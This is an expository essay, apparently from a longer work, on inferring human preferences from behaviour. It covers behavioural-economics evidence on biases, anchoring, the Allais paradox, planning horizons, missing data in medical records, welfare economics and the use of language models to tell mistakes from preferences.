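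One comparison comes close to the ideal test because it describes the same options in two ways. In the original amounts, the plain version offers a choice between a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. In the two-stage version, the player has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage and must choose beforehand between 3,000 for certain at that stage and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. The overall chances are the same in both versions, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. People in the 2020 study split almost evenly on the plain version, 51 to 49, but favoured the 3,000 in the two-stage version, and the difference appeared in all 19 countries. The Boltzmann model predicts an even split for someone who is indifferent, whatever β is, so it can't easily explain why the two-stage description makes people lean one way.

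The evidence that people overvalue certainty is less clear. Suppose someone prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and chooses the 3,000 in 88 per cent of cases because βΔ = 2, where Δ is the gap in expected utility and β is how consistently the person chooses the better option. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Under expected utility theory this also divides the gap by four, so the person now chooses the 3,000 in only 62 per cent of cases. Across pairs of these choices, they will switch from the 3,000 to the 4,000 in 33 per cent and from the 4,000 to the 3,000 in only 7 per cent. In this example, noise acting on a smaller gap produces what looks like a special liking for certainty.

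Across all comparisons in the 2020 study, 47 per cent of the pairs of answers fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory, and 9 per cent fitted neither. Noise of this kind probably explains some of that difference, but the two-stage result suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

Biases about probability can distort an inferred reward. Suppose someone pays 5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 4,000, and also pays 5 to insure against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 4,000. An observer who assumes the person weighs probabilities correctly must conclude that they find large wins unusually attractive and large losses unusually painful. But if the person treats a one-in-a-thousand chance as two in a thousand, each purchase is worth 8 to them and costs 5, and they might value money normally.

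Studies of wording effects have had mixed results. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (2025) repeated several well-known problems about how people think of money. In one, 84 per cent of participants avoided risk when the problem involved gains and 56 per cent when it involved losses, a fairly large effect (0.41 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). An observer could fit both figures with noise alone by making β about seven times smaller for losses, but β would then describe a bias.

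In another problem, 90 per cent of participants would still buy a theatre ticket after losing $10, compared with 77 per cent after losing a ticket they had already bought. The effect size was small, at 0.17. A third result failed to replicate, as participants were not reliably more willing to spend 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 purchase than on a $125 one.

The size of a bias also varies between studies that use similar questions. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* compared its participants with the Italians in Ruggeri's sample and found different choices on six of eight gambles. On one gamble, 57 per cent of its participants chose the more certain option, compared with 31 per cent of Ruggeri's Italians. A behavioural model that used a bias measured in one of these groups would therefore mispredict the other group's choices.

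### Choices between now and later

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested how 13,629 people in 61 countries chose between sooner and later amounts of money. Participants first chose between about 10 per cent of a typical monthly household income now and 110 per cent of that amount in a year ($500 or $550 for Americans). Later questions varied the amounts, delays and wording, and included payments as well as gains.

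The researchers looked for five patterns that exponential discounting rules out. One is present bias, their name for the reversal described earlier for hyperbolic discounting. Another is gain–loss asymmetry. Someone who would take $500 now over $550 in a year discounts the future steeply, so they should also prefer paying $550 in a year to paying $500 now, but many such people would rather pay the $500 now.

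Of the participants, 54 per cent showed at least one of the five patterns and 33 per cent showed more than one. Gain–loss asymmetry was the most common, at 40.1 per cent, and the rarest of the four main patterns appeared in 13.8 per cent. If the researchers scored each pattern from a single pair of answers, noise alone could produce a rate of up to 25 per cent. Gain–loss asymmetry exceeds that rate, but to rule out noise for the rarer patterns, we would also need to know how many people switched in the opposite direction.

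Even if every case were a real bias, nearly half of the participants showed none of these patterns, so an observer who assumed that everyone is present-biased would be wrong about many people. Knowing someone's nationality would not help much, because differences between countries explained at most 20 per cent of the variation in how strongly people discounted.

Some of the variation between countries probably reflects circumstances. On a scale from 0 to 19, where higher scores mean a stronger preference for money now, Japan had the lowest average (7.1) and Argentina the highest (14.1). Ruggeri and colleagues found that very high inflation was associated with steeper discounting. If prices rise by 50 per cent in a year, 550 pesos received a year from now will buy only what 367 buy today, so taking 500 now is sensible. An observer who ignored inflation would mistake a correct belief about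 prices for impatience.

All of these choices were hypothetical. Somewhat reassuringly, Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* that, of the survey questions they tried, hypothetical versions of an experiment correlated most strongly with people's behaviour in the real one.

### Whether any utility function fits

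Some researchers ask more generally whether a person's choices are consistent with any utility function. Suppose someone has 100 tokens to spend on points in two accounts. On Monday a point costs 1 token in account X and 2 in account Y, and they buy 20 points in X and 40 in Y. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and they buy 40 in X and 20 in Y. Each purchase uses all 100 tokens, but on each day the other day's purchase would have cost only 80. The person has passed up each bundle when it was cheaper than the one they bought, and no utility function that values extra points can explain both choices.

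Economists measure such inconsistency by how far they would have to shrink the person's budgets to remove every contradiction. In this example, the budgets would have to shrink to 80 per cent of their original size, so the person scores 0.80, where 1 means perfectly consistent.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 such choices each. A computer then picked one choice and one of the two accounts at random, and the person received 25 cents for each point in that account. The average score was 0.881. Older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger people, and people on low incomes 3.3 percentage points lower than those on high incomes.

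Consistency is a weak requirement. Someone who always puts everything into account X scores a perfect 1, even when X is the more expensive account. But each account is equally likely to pay out, so buying more of the expensive one is a mistake whatever the person thinks about risk. When Choi and colleagues also counted such mistakes, the average score fell to 0.733.

These scores are evidence against perfect optimality, but they don't show whether the errors are systematic. A Boltzmann-rational person makes contradictory choices too, and Choi and colleagues list both slips and cognitive biases as possible causes. The test can also miss a strong bias, as it does with the person who always chooses X.

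*On the relation between rationality and consistency* (Caliari, 2026) reports an experiment in which less sophisticated people often looked consistent because they followed simple rules, while more sophisticated people looked inconsistent because they deliberately varied their choices. An observer who mistook this variation for carelessness would underestimate how well the more sophisticated people choose.

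### How far ahead people plan

There is good evidence that people look only a limited distance ahead, whereas the standard behavioural models assume that they consider all future rewards. Quentin Huys and colleagues found in 2012 that models with a limited planning horizon explained people's choices better than one with a full horizon, and that people often stopped considering a path once it involved a large loss. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues found in 2016 that people plan less far ahead under time pressure.

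In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used two computer games to test a behavioural model in which people's foresight can vary with the situation. In the first, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a series of roads within 30 seconds. They earned points for progress and for finishing early, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points for a collision, depending on the vehicle's colour. Most played over 100 rounds. In the second, 47 people from an earlier study drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every other car. Driving faster earned more points, but a crash ended the round.

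The standard method in the comparison trains two programs against each other. One learns to distinguish the participant's moves from those of the other program, a simulated player, and the researchers extract a reward function from the first program's outputs. The simulated player learns to earn that reward, which makes its moves more like the participant's. The simulated player takes all future rewards into account.

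Kim and colleagues replaced the single simulated player with four that share one reward function. In the crossing game, these players add up the rewards of the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and a learned estimate of later rewards. In the highway game, they look between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead. Another program learns from the participant's moves how much weight to give each player in each situation.

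The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant and tested it on maps or traffic scenarios left out of training. The table shows how often each model's most likely action was the one the participant took.

| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, all future rewards | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One limited depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mix of depths, fixed within a round | 0.617 | 0.675 |
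| Mix of depths, changing with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Simply limiting the depth produced most of the improvement over the standard method in the crossing game, but in the highway game about half came from letting the depth change with the situation. Direct imitation still predicted best in both games, so a researcher who only wanted to predict these people's moves would not need a reward function.

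The gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the participants planned only a few steps ahead. Each simulated player still uses an estimate of what happens after its horizon. Kim and colleagues show that if these estimates were perfect, actions would receive the same credit on average at every depth. The differences between the players therefore depend on errors in the estimates, which may not resemble the limits of human foresight.

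The inferred depths were only weakly related to personality. People who reported more anxiety varied their depth less, but the correlation of −0.30 was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for task score. In the highway game, the inferred change in a person's depth near other cars also varied widely between training runs.

### Whether the wrong planner changed the reward

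Kim and colleagues also compared the reward functions that the two methods, which use different planners, learned for each participant. In the highway game the average correlation was 0.857, about the same as between two runs of either method with different random starting points.

In the crossing game, the correlation between the two methods' rewards was about 0.75, compared with 0.80 between runs of the new method and 0.85 between runs of the standard one. The planner therefore affected the reward somewhat. The two rewards differed most when the pedestrian was off the road and a car was very close. Both favoured moving forward over waiting, but on a scale from −1 to 1 the preference was 0.20 under the standard method and 0.05 under the new one. A machine that acted on the wrong reward in this situation could do serious harm.

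In these two games, the wrong planner mainly harmed prediction. This is some evidence against the view that a mistaken planner usually ruins the inferred reward, but the comparison has several limits.

Nobody knows the participants' real reward functions, so agreement between the methods doesn't show that either is right. If participants misjudged the speed of approaching cars, for example, both methods would count the resulting moves as evidence of what they wanted. Kim and colleagues say they don't treat the learned reward as the true one.

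Two reward functions can also be highly correlated but differ in which action is best. If one gives five actions the values 10, 9, 0, 0 and 0, and the other gives them 9, 10, 0, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.99.

The new method's simulated players also received some of the game's rewards during training, such as a penalty for crashing, so the learned reward did not have to account for all of their behaviour. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards only within the game that produced them. They did not test the rewards under new conditions, which is where Skalse and Abate's worst cases arise.

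### When noise looks like bias

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that researchers find biases even where there are none, a tendency he calls the "bias bias". Among other things, he says they mistake random error for systematic error.

*Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* reports results that show how easily this could happen. In 11 countries, 561 people chose between 1 point for certain and a chance of 10 points. The table compares their choices with two Boltzmann models fitted to the pooled figures. In the first model, 10 points are worth 10 times as much as 1 point, and β = 0.31. In the second, they are worth only 4.6 times as much, and β = 0.76.

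| Chance of 10 points | People who took it | Points at face value | 10 points worth 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 75% | 79% | 88% | 87% |
| 50% | 72% | 77% | 73% |
| 25% | 53% | 61% | 53% |

As risk rises, fewer people take the option with the higher average payoff. Noise alone accounts for most of this apparent loss of rationality, and a modest change to the reward function accounts for most of the rest. Where Gigerenzer's complaint is correct because a supposed bias was noise or an ordinary preference, the Boltzmann model can still explain the behavior.

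He also complains that researchers mistake intelligent inferences for errors. Suppose a disease threatens to kill 600 people, and one can either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. People are more willing to gamble when the certain option is described as 400 people dying. A sensible listener might take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions would not be equivalent. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that the effect remains when the descriptions are complete, so this can't be the whole explanation. Even if it were, the Boltzmann model would be no better off, because an observer would still have to know what the person took the words to mean.

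Gigerenzer also claims that simple rules of thumb often work well in the environments where people use them. Kim and colleagues tested a rule based on the time until a collision. In the highway game, the rule matched direct imitation at 0.794 and beat every method that learned a reward, although the rule and imitation may both have scored well mainly by predicting the most common action. In the crossing game, the rule scored only 0.485.

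Someone can drive well by following a good rule of thumb without being Boltzmann-rational. A driver who brakes whenever the car ahead is less than two seconds away will do so just as reliably whether a crash would be minor or fatal. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model would infer that the driver minds both kinds of crash equally. So even if following such a rule is good judgement rather than an error, the observer is still assuming the wrong planner.

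Disputes over particular biases help the Boltzmann model more directly. One concerns *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (2026) reports two experiments in which people showed no loss aversion, although they avoided risk and gave too much weight to rare events. The participants or the currency might explain why this result differs from earlier work. If loss aversion turns out to be rare, observers will have one fewer bias to account for, but the other biases found in these experiments remain.

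Smaller biases in replications also help, because the Boltzmann model correctly infers which option a person prefers as long as the bias is weaker than the preference. But a bias half as large as the original experiment suggested still reverses the inferred preference if it is stronger than the actual one.

### Biases as a sensible use of limited thought

Another defence of human rationality, called *resource rationality*, is that people make systematic errors for good reasons. Thinking takes time and effort, so a person who spends the right amount on each decision will still get some decisions wrong.

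Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, apply it to attention. In their model a driver first decides which objects on the road to think about and then plans as if the others weren't there. The value of thinking about a set of objects C is

V(π_C) − |C|,

where V(π_C) is the expected total reward of the resulting plan and |C| is the number of objects, so each one costs 1 unit of effort. If ignoring a patch of ice would lose 4 units on average, the driver should think about it. If it would lose half a unit, the driver should not.

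The model also allows for habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota will look out for ice, while someone from southern California may not. In one simulation, a driver who slips on ice can hit a parked car and lose 100 units. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice drives over one of two patches, and one with a strong habit drives over both. An observer who assumes that these drivers noticed the ice would conclude that they don't much mind the risk.

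Resource rationality comes closer to justifying the Boltzmann model than Gigerenzer's rules of thumb do, because it explains the model's central prediction that serious mistakes are rare. Matějka and McKay derived the softmax formula for single choices by assuming that it takes effort to find out which option is better. But in general, a resource-rational person's errors are not independent noise. A driver who never thinks about ice makes the same mistake on every icy road, so an observer has to know what the driver takes into account before inferring what the driver wants.

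Banerjee and colleagues inferred such habits from the routes of 1,000 simulated drivers. They recovered a habit of ignoring traffic cones, which carried only a small penalty when hit, more accurately than a habit of ignoring parked cars. When an object is very dangerous, the benefit of attending to it outweighs the habit, so the habit rarely affects the driver's behaviour. This is reassuring for ordinary driving, although the test assumed that the researchers' model of attention was correct.

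### From experiments to familiar skills

Most of these experiments involve unfamiliar questions that people answer once, with little or nothing at stake. Researchers usually infer rewards from driving, flying or choosing a route, which people have practised and get feedback on. The biases might be weaker or different in these tasks.

Choi and colleagues have some evidence that laboratory results carry over to decisions outside the laboratory. Households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person in charge of their finances had a consistency score one standard deviation higher. The link hardly changed when the researchers controlled for further differences in income and circumstances. However, Caliari argues that correlations between consistency and decision-making ability may come from other features of people's choices.

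*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) made a more direct comparison by scoring the consistency of people's choices in a risk experiment and of their food purchases in a supermarket. The two scores were uncorrelated, so an observer can't use someone's errors in one setting to predict how consistent they will be in the other. This doesn't mean that people shop rationally, since they could be just as inconsistent on average in the supermarket as in the experiment.

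Kim and colleagues cite similar problems with other laboratory measures, whose results often change from one session to the next and correlate only weakly with what people say about themselves. The earlier study that supplied their highway data found that performance in the driving game was more closely related to self-reported impulsivity than traditional laboratory measures were. More realistic tasks may therefore show more accurately how people choose, but both games were still simulations in which nobody could get hurt.

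Practice seems to reduce some errors. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found in 2023 that people plan further ahead in a game as they become more expert, which brings them closer to what the standard models assume. But familiarity doesn't remove every bias. People who have smoked for years may still smoke when they would prefer not to.

Records of everyday behaviour can also be hard to interpret. Ruggeri and colleagues describe the spending of 15,568 Americans who received pandemic relief payments in 2020. Just after the money arrived, people on lower incomes spent more than 23 times their usual amount, and everyone else about 10 times. The spending could reflect the impatience that the experiments measure, but people with overdue bills had good reason to spend the money at once.

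The laboratory findings may apply better to people who rate chatbot answers. These raters choose between two descriptions on a screen, often about unfamiliar subjects, and usually don't have to live with the result. That is more like answering Kahneman and Tversky's questions than driving to work, so the biases found in the laboratory are more likely to affect a reward model trained on such ratings than a reward function learned from commuters.

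## Telling a mistake from an unusual preference

Experiments can show that people repeatedly depart from a model of rational choice in the same direction, but not whether the people are making a mistake or the model is wrong about what they want. Someone who eats fish every Friday also follows a pattern, and nobody calls it a bias. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong takes anchoring as one of the clearest biases and asks why we are so certain that it isn't "an odd reward function".

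A third possibility is that the person knew something the observer did not, as Ana does on the evenings when her friend is at the noodle bar.

### Anchoring

The best-known evidence that a random number can change what people will pay comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

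Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The averages for a box of Belgian chocolates were $21 and $10.

The offers were otherwise orderly. More than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues think that people often have only a rough idea of what a product is worth to them, settle on a figure for arbitrary reasons, and then keep their later choices consistent with it. An observer could therefore find a utility function that fits a student's choices without ever learning that a different social security number would have led to a different function.

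Suppose one of these students would offer $56 for the keyboard after thinking of a high number and $16 after thinking of a low one.

| Reading | Why the offer changes | What an assistant shopping for the student should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The keyboard is worth the same to the student either way, and the number distorts the estimate | Ignore the number |
| Odd reward | The student likes to pay a price close to the last number they thought about | Pay more after a high number |
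| Missing information | The number tells the student something about the keyboard | Find out what the student learned |

The third reading is implausible here, because the students knew where their numbers came from. It is even harder to defend in another of the experiments, where 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise through headphones. Some had to say whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The first group later asked for an average of 40 cents to hear more of it, and the second group asked for 60. Everyone had heard the noise, so the second group had no better information about how unpleasant it was.

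No experiment of this kind rules out the odd reward. People reject that reading because they don't believe anyone cares about matching prices to random digits. If a student offered more for the chocolates after learning that a friend had made them, most people would call that a preference, even though the offer would again depend on something other than taste. Calling anchoring a bias therefore relies on a view about what can matter to people, much like Lewis's charity about basic values.

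The anchoring effect is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and, according to the research-methods blog Data Colada, found a 29 per cent difference between the two groups, about half the original difference. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis, who found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for gambles.

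*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results from the whole literature, most of them about other kinds of judgement. The average effect is large, about 0.8 standard deviations, and stays large after a correction for unpublished failures. But the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchoring number is random or when people have money at stake, and both conditions applied to the students with their social security numbers.

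An observer who wants to correct for anchoring, and who takes the original keyboard figures at face value, would divide a student's offer of $56 by 3.5 and conclude that the keyboard is worth $16 to the student. If the student isn't susceptible to anchoring, the observer has treated a real preference as a bias.

### The Allais paradox

Almost everyone agrees that anchoring on a random number is a mistake, but there is no such agreement about a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* gives a version in dollars.

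| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. But the second choice is only the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options. Expected utility theory holds that something common to both options should make no difference. If nothing has a utility of 0, taking the certain million implies

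u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m), and so 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m).

Taking the riskier option in the second choice implies the opposite, so no utility function for money can explain both.

Suppose $1 million is worth 1 to someone and $5 million is worth 1.2. The riskier option is then slightly better in both choices, by 1.01 to 1 in the first and by 0.12 to 0.11 in the second. Each reading in the table makes the certain million more attractive than the gamble without reversing the second choice.

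| Reading | What the observer left out | Worth of the gamble in the first choice | What an assistant should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | The person treats the 1% chance of nothing as if it were 3% | 0.12 + 0.87 = 0.99 | The gamble |
| Odd reward | Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worth −2 | 1.01 − 0.02 = 0.99 | The certain million |
| Missing information | The person knows that gambles like these go unpaid 2% of the time | 0.98 × 1.01 = 0.99 | The certain million |

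The odd reward is much easier to sympathise with here than in the keyboard case. Plenty of people would feel dreadful about losing a million dollars they could have had for certain, and it isn't obvious that they should ignore that feeling when they choose.

Economists now usually cite the paradox as evidence that expected utility theory describes people badly. Mongin (2019) argues that Allais meant it as a challenge to the theory's account of rational choice. By the time of a 1952 conference in Paris, most of the theory's defenders had conceded that real people don't follow it, and the dispute was over whether a rational person should. Allais thought a prudent person could reasonably give extra weight to certainty. He proposed to find out what is rational by observing people whom everyone accepts as rational, and he put his questions mainly to decision theorists and his own students. Leonard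 Savage, one of the theory's leading defenders, gave answers that violated it, but later wrote that he had reconsidered and corrected an error.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would also change their minds. As Mongin describes it, 29 people made the two choices, read an argument against whatever they had chosen, and then chose again. In the final round, 17 chose as Allais would have expected. Slovic and Tversky then gave the same arguments to a second group, who rated them before choosing. This group tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their choices followed expected utility theory.

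Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results and drew no conclusion. An observer who wanted to use people's own judgement as the standard would have the same difficulty, because that judgement seems to depend on whether they choose first or evaluate the arguments first.

### When the record is incomplete

The third reading explains anchoring poorly, but it is often a good explanation outside the laboratory, where observers work from records made for another purpose. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B to everyone else. If the hospital's data leave out blood pressure, an observer will conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly for one patient in four,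 even though they choose correctly every time.

Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are nearly optimal and ask how much information would have to be missing for that to be true. Each *episode*, such as one patient's stay in hospital, gets an unknown quantity zₙ that stands for everything the record leaves out. The task is to

minimise Σ‖zₙ‖ subject to Σ‖aₙₜ − π\*(zₙ, xₙₜ)‖ ≤ ζ,

where xₙₜ is what the record contains at time t of episode n, aₙₜ is the action taken, π\* is the optimal policy for the inferred reward function, and ζ is the amount of mismatch the observer will tolerate.

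The size of zₙ means something only if its effect on the reward is fixed. Otherwise, the observer could halve zₙ and double its influence without changing any prediction. Benac and colleagues therefore let zₙ add to or subtract from the reward for particular actions in particular regions of the data. They first fit one reward function to all the episodes with a version of the maximum-entropy method. They then hold that function fixed and look for the smallest adjustments in each episode that would explain the actions it doesn't explain.

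They first tried this on simulated agents that moved around a map and turned left or right at a fork, depending on a variable hidden from the observer. The extra rewards averaged 1.2 in size with one fork, 1.1 with two forks that depended on the same variable, and 2.7 with two forks that depended on separate variables. So the measure increased with the amount of hidden information, not the number of puzzling decisions.

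The next tests used a simulator of chemotherapy decisions and real records of how doctors treated low blood pressure in intensive care. Benac and colleagues hid different parts of each data set from the observer. The table shows how many actions the model matched with and without the extra rewards.

| Data | What the observer sees | Matched before | Matched after | Size of extra rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
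| Cancer simulator | Everything but one weak predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Time and 14 clinical measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

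The extra rewards grew as the observer had less of the useful information, and adding measurements with little relevance to treatment hardly changed them. Even with all the recorded measurements, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning matched only 63 per cent of the intensive-care decisions. Benac and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have relied on information missing from the database, such as how a patient looked at the bedside.

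The higher match rates are weak evidence for this, because the method fits the extra rewards to each episode's own actions, and large enough rewards could explain any actions. The method also can't distinguish between the three readings. It represents missing information as a change in reward between patients, which would equally well describe a doctor whose preferences change. It would also fit extra rewards to a doctor who chose badly on some days. If every doctor made the same mistake with every patient, the first step would count the mistake as part of the shared reward function, and the extra rewards would not reveal it.

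The method does provide a number that someone can check. If a hospital began recording bedside assessments and the extra rewards shrank, as they did when the observer saw more clinical measurements, the doctors would look better informed than the old data suggested. If the extra rewards stayed the same, the case for some other explanation would be stronger.

### The same dispute in economics

Economists face this problem whenever they use people's choices to judge whether a policy makes those people better off.

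Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that choices are consistent or inconsistent only in relation to what the person is trying to do. One of his examples is a guest who takes nothing when there is one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. The guest seems to prefer nothing to an apple and then an apple to nothing, but is only being polite. In another example, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home when offered a choice of tea or cocaine because of what the offer suggests about the acquaintance.

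The apple example involves a reward that the observer overlooked, and the tea example involves missing information. An observer can remove both contradictions by describing the options more fully, for example by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "an apple". But this method can remove any contradiction. If "a keyboard after thinking of 90" is a different option from "a keyboard after thinking of 10", anchoring no longer looks like a mistake. The choices alone don't show which differences between situations are relevant, so someone has to decide.

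Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in papers from 2007 and 2008 that choices can reveal mistakes if the economist adds a modest assumption about what people care about. Suppose someone commits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin is due to land tails after a run of heads, and would rather have $10 if the next toss is tails than $11 if it is heads. This choice alone doesn't prove a mistake, because they might enjoy money more when a coin shows tails. But if we assume that they care only about the money, and value a dollar the same either way, they must believe that the chance of tails is above 11/21, or about 52 per cent. That belief is false because the coin is fair, so the choice reveals a mistake.

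The argument uses an assumption about part of the reward function to learn something about the planner. It works well for coins, because everyone knows the correct probability. It could also work for a smoker who underestimates the risk of cancer, since bets might reveal that belief. It helps less with a smoker who knows the risks and gives in to a craving, because no false belief is involved.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge welfare without a full theory of mistakes. Under the rule they published in 2009, option x is better for a person than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. If the most a student will pay for a keyboard varies between $16 and $56 depending on a random number, buying it for $10 makes the student better off and buying it for $60 makes them worse off. At prices in between, the rule doesn't determine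 whether buying it makes the student better or worse off.

Under the rule, both of the usual choices in the Allais paradox count as preferences, because the choices involve different gambles and the rule doesn't require an expected utility function. But an error that someone makes in all circumstances also counts as a preference, so the rule implies that a person who smokes whenever cigarettes are available is better off smoking. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to discard choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who step in front of a car because they looked the wrong way, not because they want to be hit. Discarding those choices seems right, but each decision to discard a choice requires a small theory of mistakes, and the rule's results depend on that theory.

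Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a more basic objection in 2016. Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, attention or self-control. Infante and colleagues say this treats people as if each had a perfectly rational agent inside, with stable preferences that human psychology distorts. They see no evidence that such an agent exists.

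Suppose Clara takes a doughnut when doughnuts are at the front of the canteen counter and a salad when salads are. Imagine someone with the same feelings who reasons perfectly, remembers everything and never overlooks an option. Infante and colleagues ask why this person's choice should be independent of the display. Clara can't work out by logic whether she likes doughnuts more than salad. If her appetite depends on what she sees first, a perfect reasoner with the same appetite might choose as she does. An observer trying to infer which food she prefers regardless of the display would then be looking for a preference she doesn't have.

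The anchoring experiments give this objection some support. Ariely and colleagues suggest that their students either had no personal value for ordinary products or couldn't retrieve one. But the objection doesn't apply equally to every mistake. The visitor who steps in front of a car already wanted to cross the road safely, and would say so afterwards. We can call that a mistake without assuming the visitor has stable preferences about everything else.

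### Regret and stated wishes

If choices don't show which actions are mistakes and which reflect preferences, the observer needs a judgement from another source, most obviously the person who made the choices. If someone smokes every day and says every evening that they wish they hadn't, their statements give the observer evidence that a record of their smoking doesn't contain.

To treat expressed regret as evidence of a mistake, the observer must assume that the smoker is sincere and that the later judgment has more authority than the choice to light the cigarette. Both assumptions are uncertain, and a smoker may express regret mainly because a doctor is listening. Regret can also follow a good decision. Ana is right to walk to the café, but one evening in five it is full and she goes home hungry, probably wishing she had stopped for noodles. An observer who treated every regret as a sign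 of a mistake would advise her to eat somewhere she likes less.

Asking people directly about their values has a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed people's answers, and other research on how people overlook their own biases. The answers may therefore contain the errors the observer hoped to remove.

### Choices after reflection

A second approach is to let people think again, or give them better information, and treat their revised choice as the real one. This assumes that reflection corrects mistakes without changing what the person wants. That assumption is most convincing when the new information is a plain fact, such as whether Ben's café has free tables.

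Reflection on principles gives less stable results. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then looked for conflicts with their actual choices. 83 per cent wanted to follow the rule that the Allais pattern breaks, and three-quarters of those then broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34 per cent of this group changed their choices and 16 per cent gave up the rule. On this evidence, more people regard the pattern as a mistake than as a considered preference, though half of the group kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

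The result differs when people read arguments about the particular gambles, as they did in a 1974 experiment. In a larger version of that experiment, with real money at stake, 60 of 147 people broke the rule at first, and 61 did so after reading an argument against their original choices. Of those 61, 50 followed the pattern that Allais had defended. So reflection supports Savage's rule when people consider it in general terms, but not when they consider it together with the gambles.

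Mongin describes a stricter procedure, in which the experimenter treats people as rational only if their final choices agree with the rules they accept. People who leave a conflict unresolved would fail, but those who accept the rule and follow it would pass, as would those who prefer certainty on principle and choose accordingly. The Allais pattern may be a mistake for some people and a preference for others, in which case an observer can't correct it in everyone.

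### Agreement among observers

Observers could also rely on whether most people would call a choice a mistake. Most people would agree that anchoring is a mistake but would be divided on the Allais paradox, which matches how confident an observer should probably be in each case. This approach assumes that the people judging correctly understand what can matter to someone, so it is least reliable for people with unusual tastes.

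It also assumes that the judges know what the person knew. Ten experts who reviewed the hospital data without the blood pressure readings might all agree that the doctors made mistakes with a quarter of their patients. Their agreement would show only that they all lacked the same information.

### Language models

Armstrong has proposed getting these judgements from language models, which learn from vast amounts of text in which people explain and criticise each other's behaviour. In *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, he tests the idea on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He told it that Kasparov had made a weak queen move while playing Deep Blue for $700,000, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The answer was that he definitely did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, the answer became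 that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning.

Both answers are sensible, but the test was easy. Armstrong had told the model that the move was weak and, in the second prompt, that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter. An observer with only a record of moves would have to work out both facts.

A commenter who repeated the test got the same answers from a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The original version gave a wide range of answers, most of them unhelpful. The judgements therefore seem to come from the people who gave the feedback and the instructions they followed, as well as from the text, so someone who uses a language model to separate mistakes from preferences is also trusting those people.

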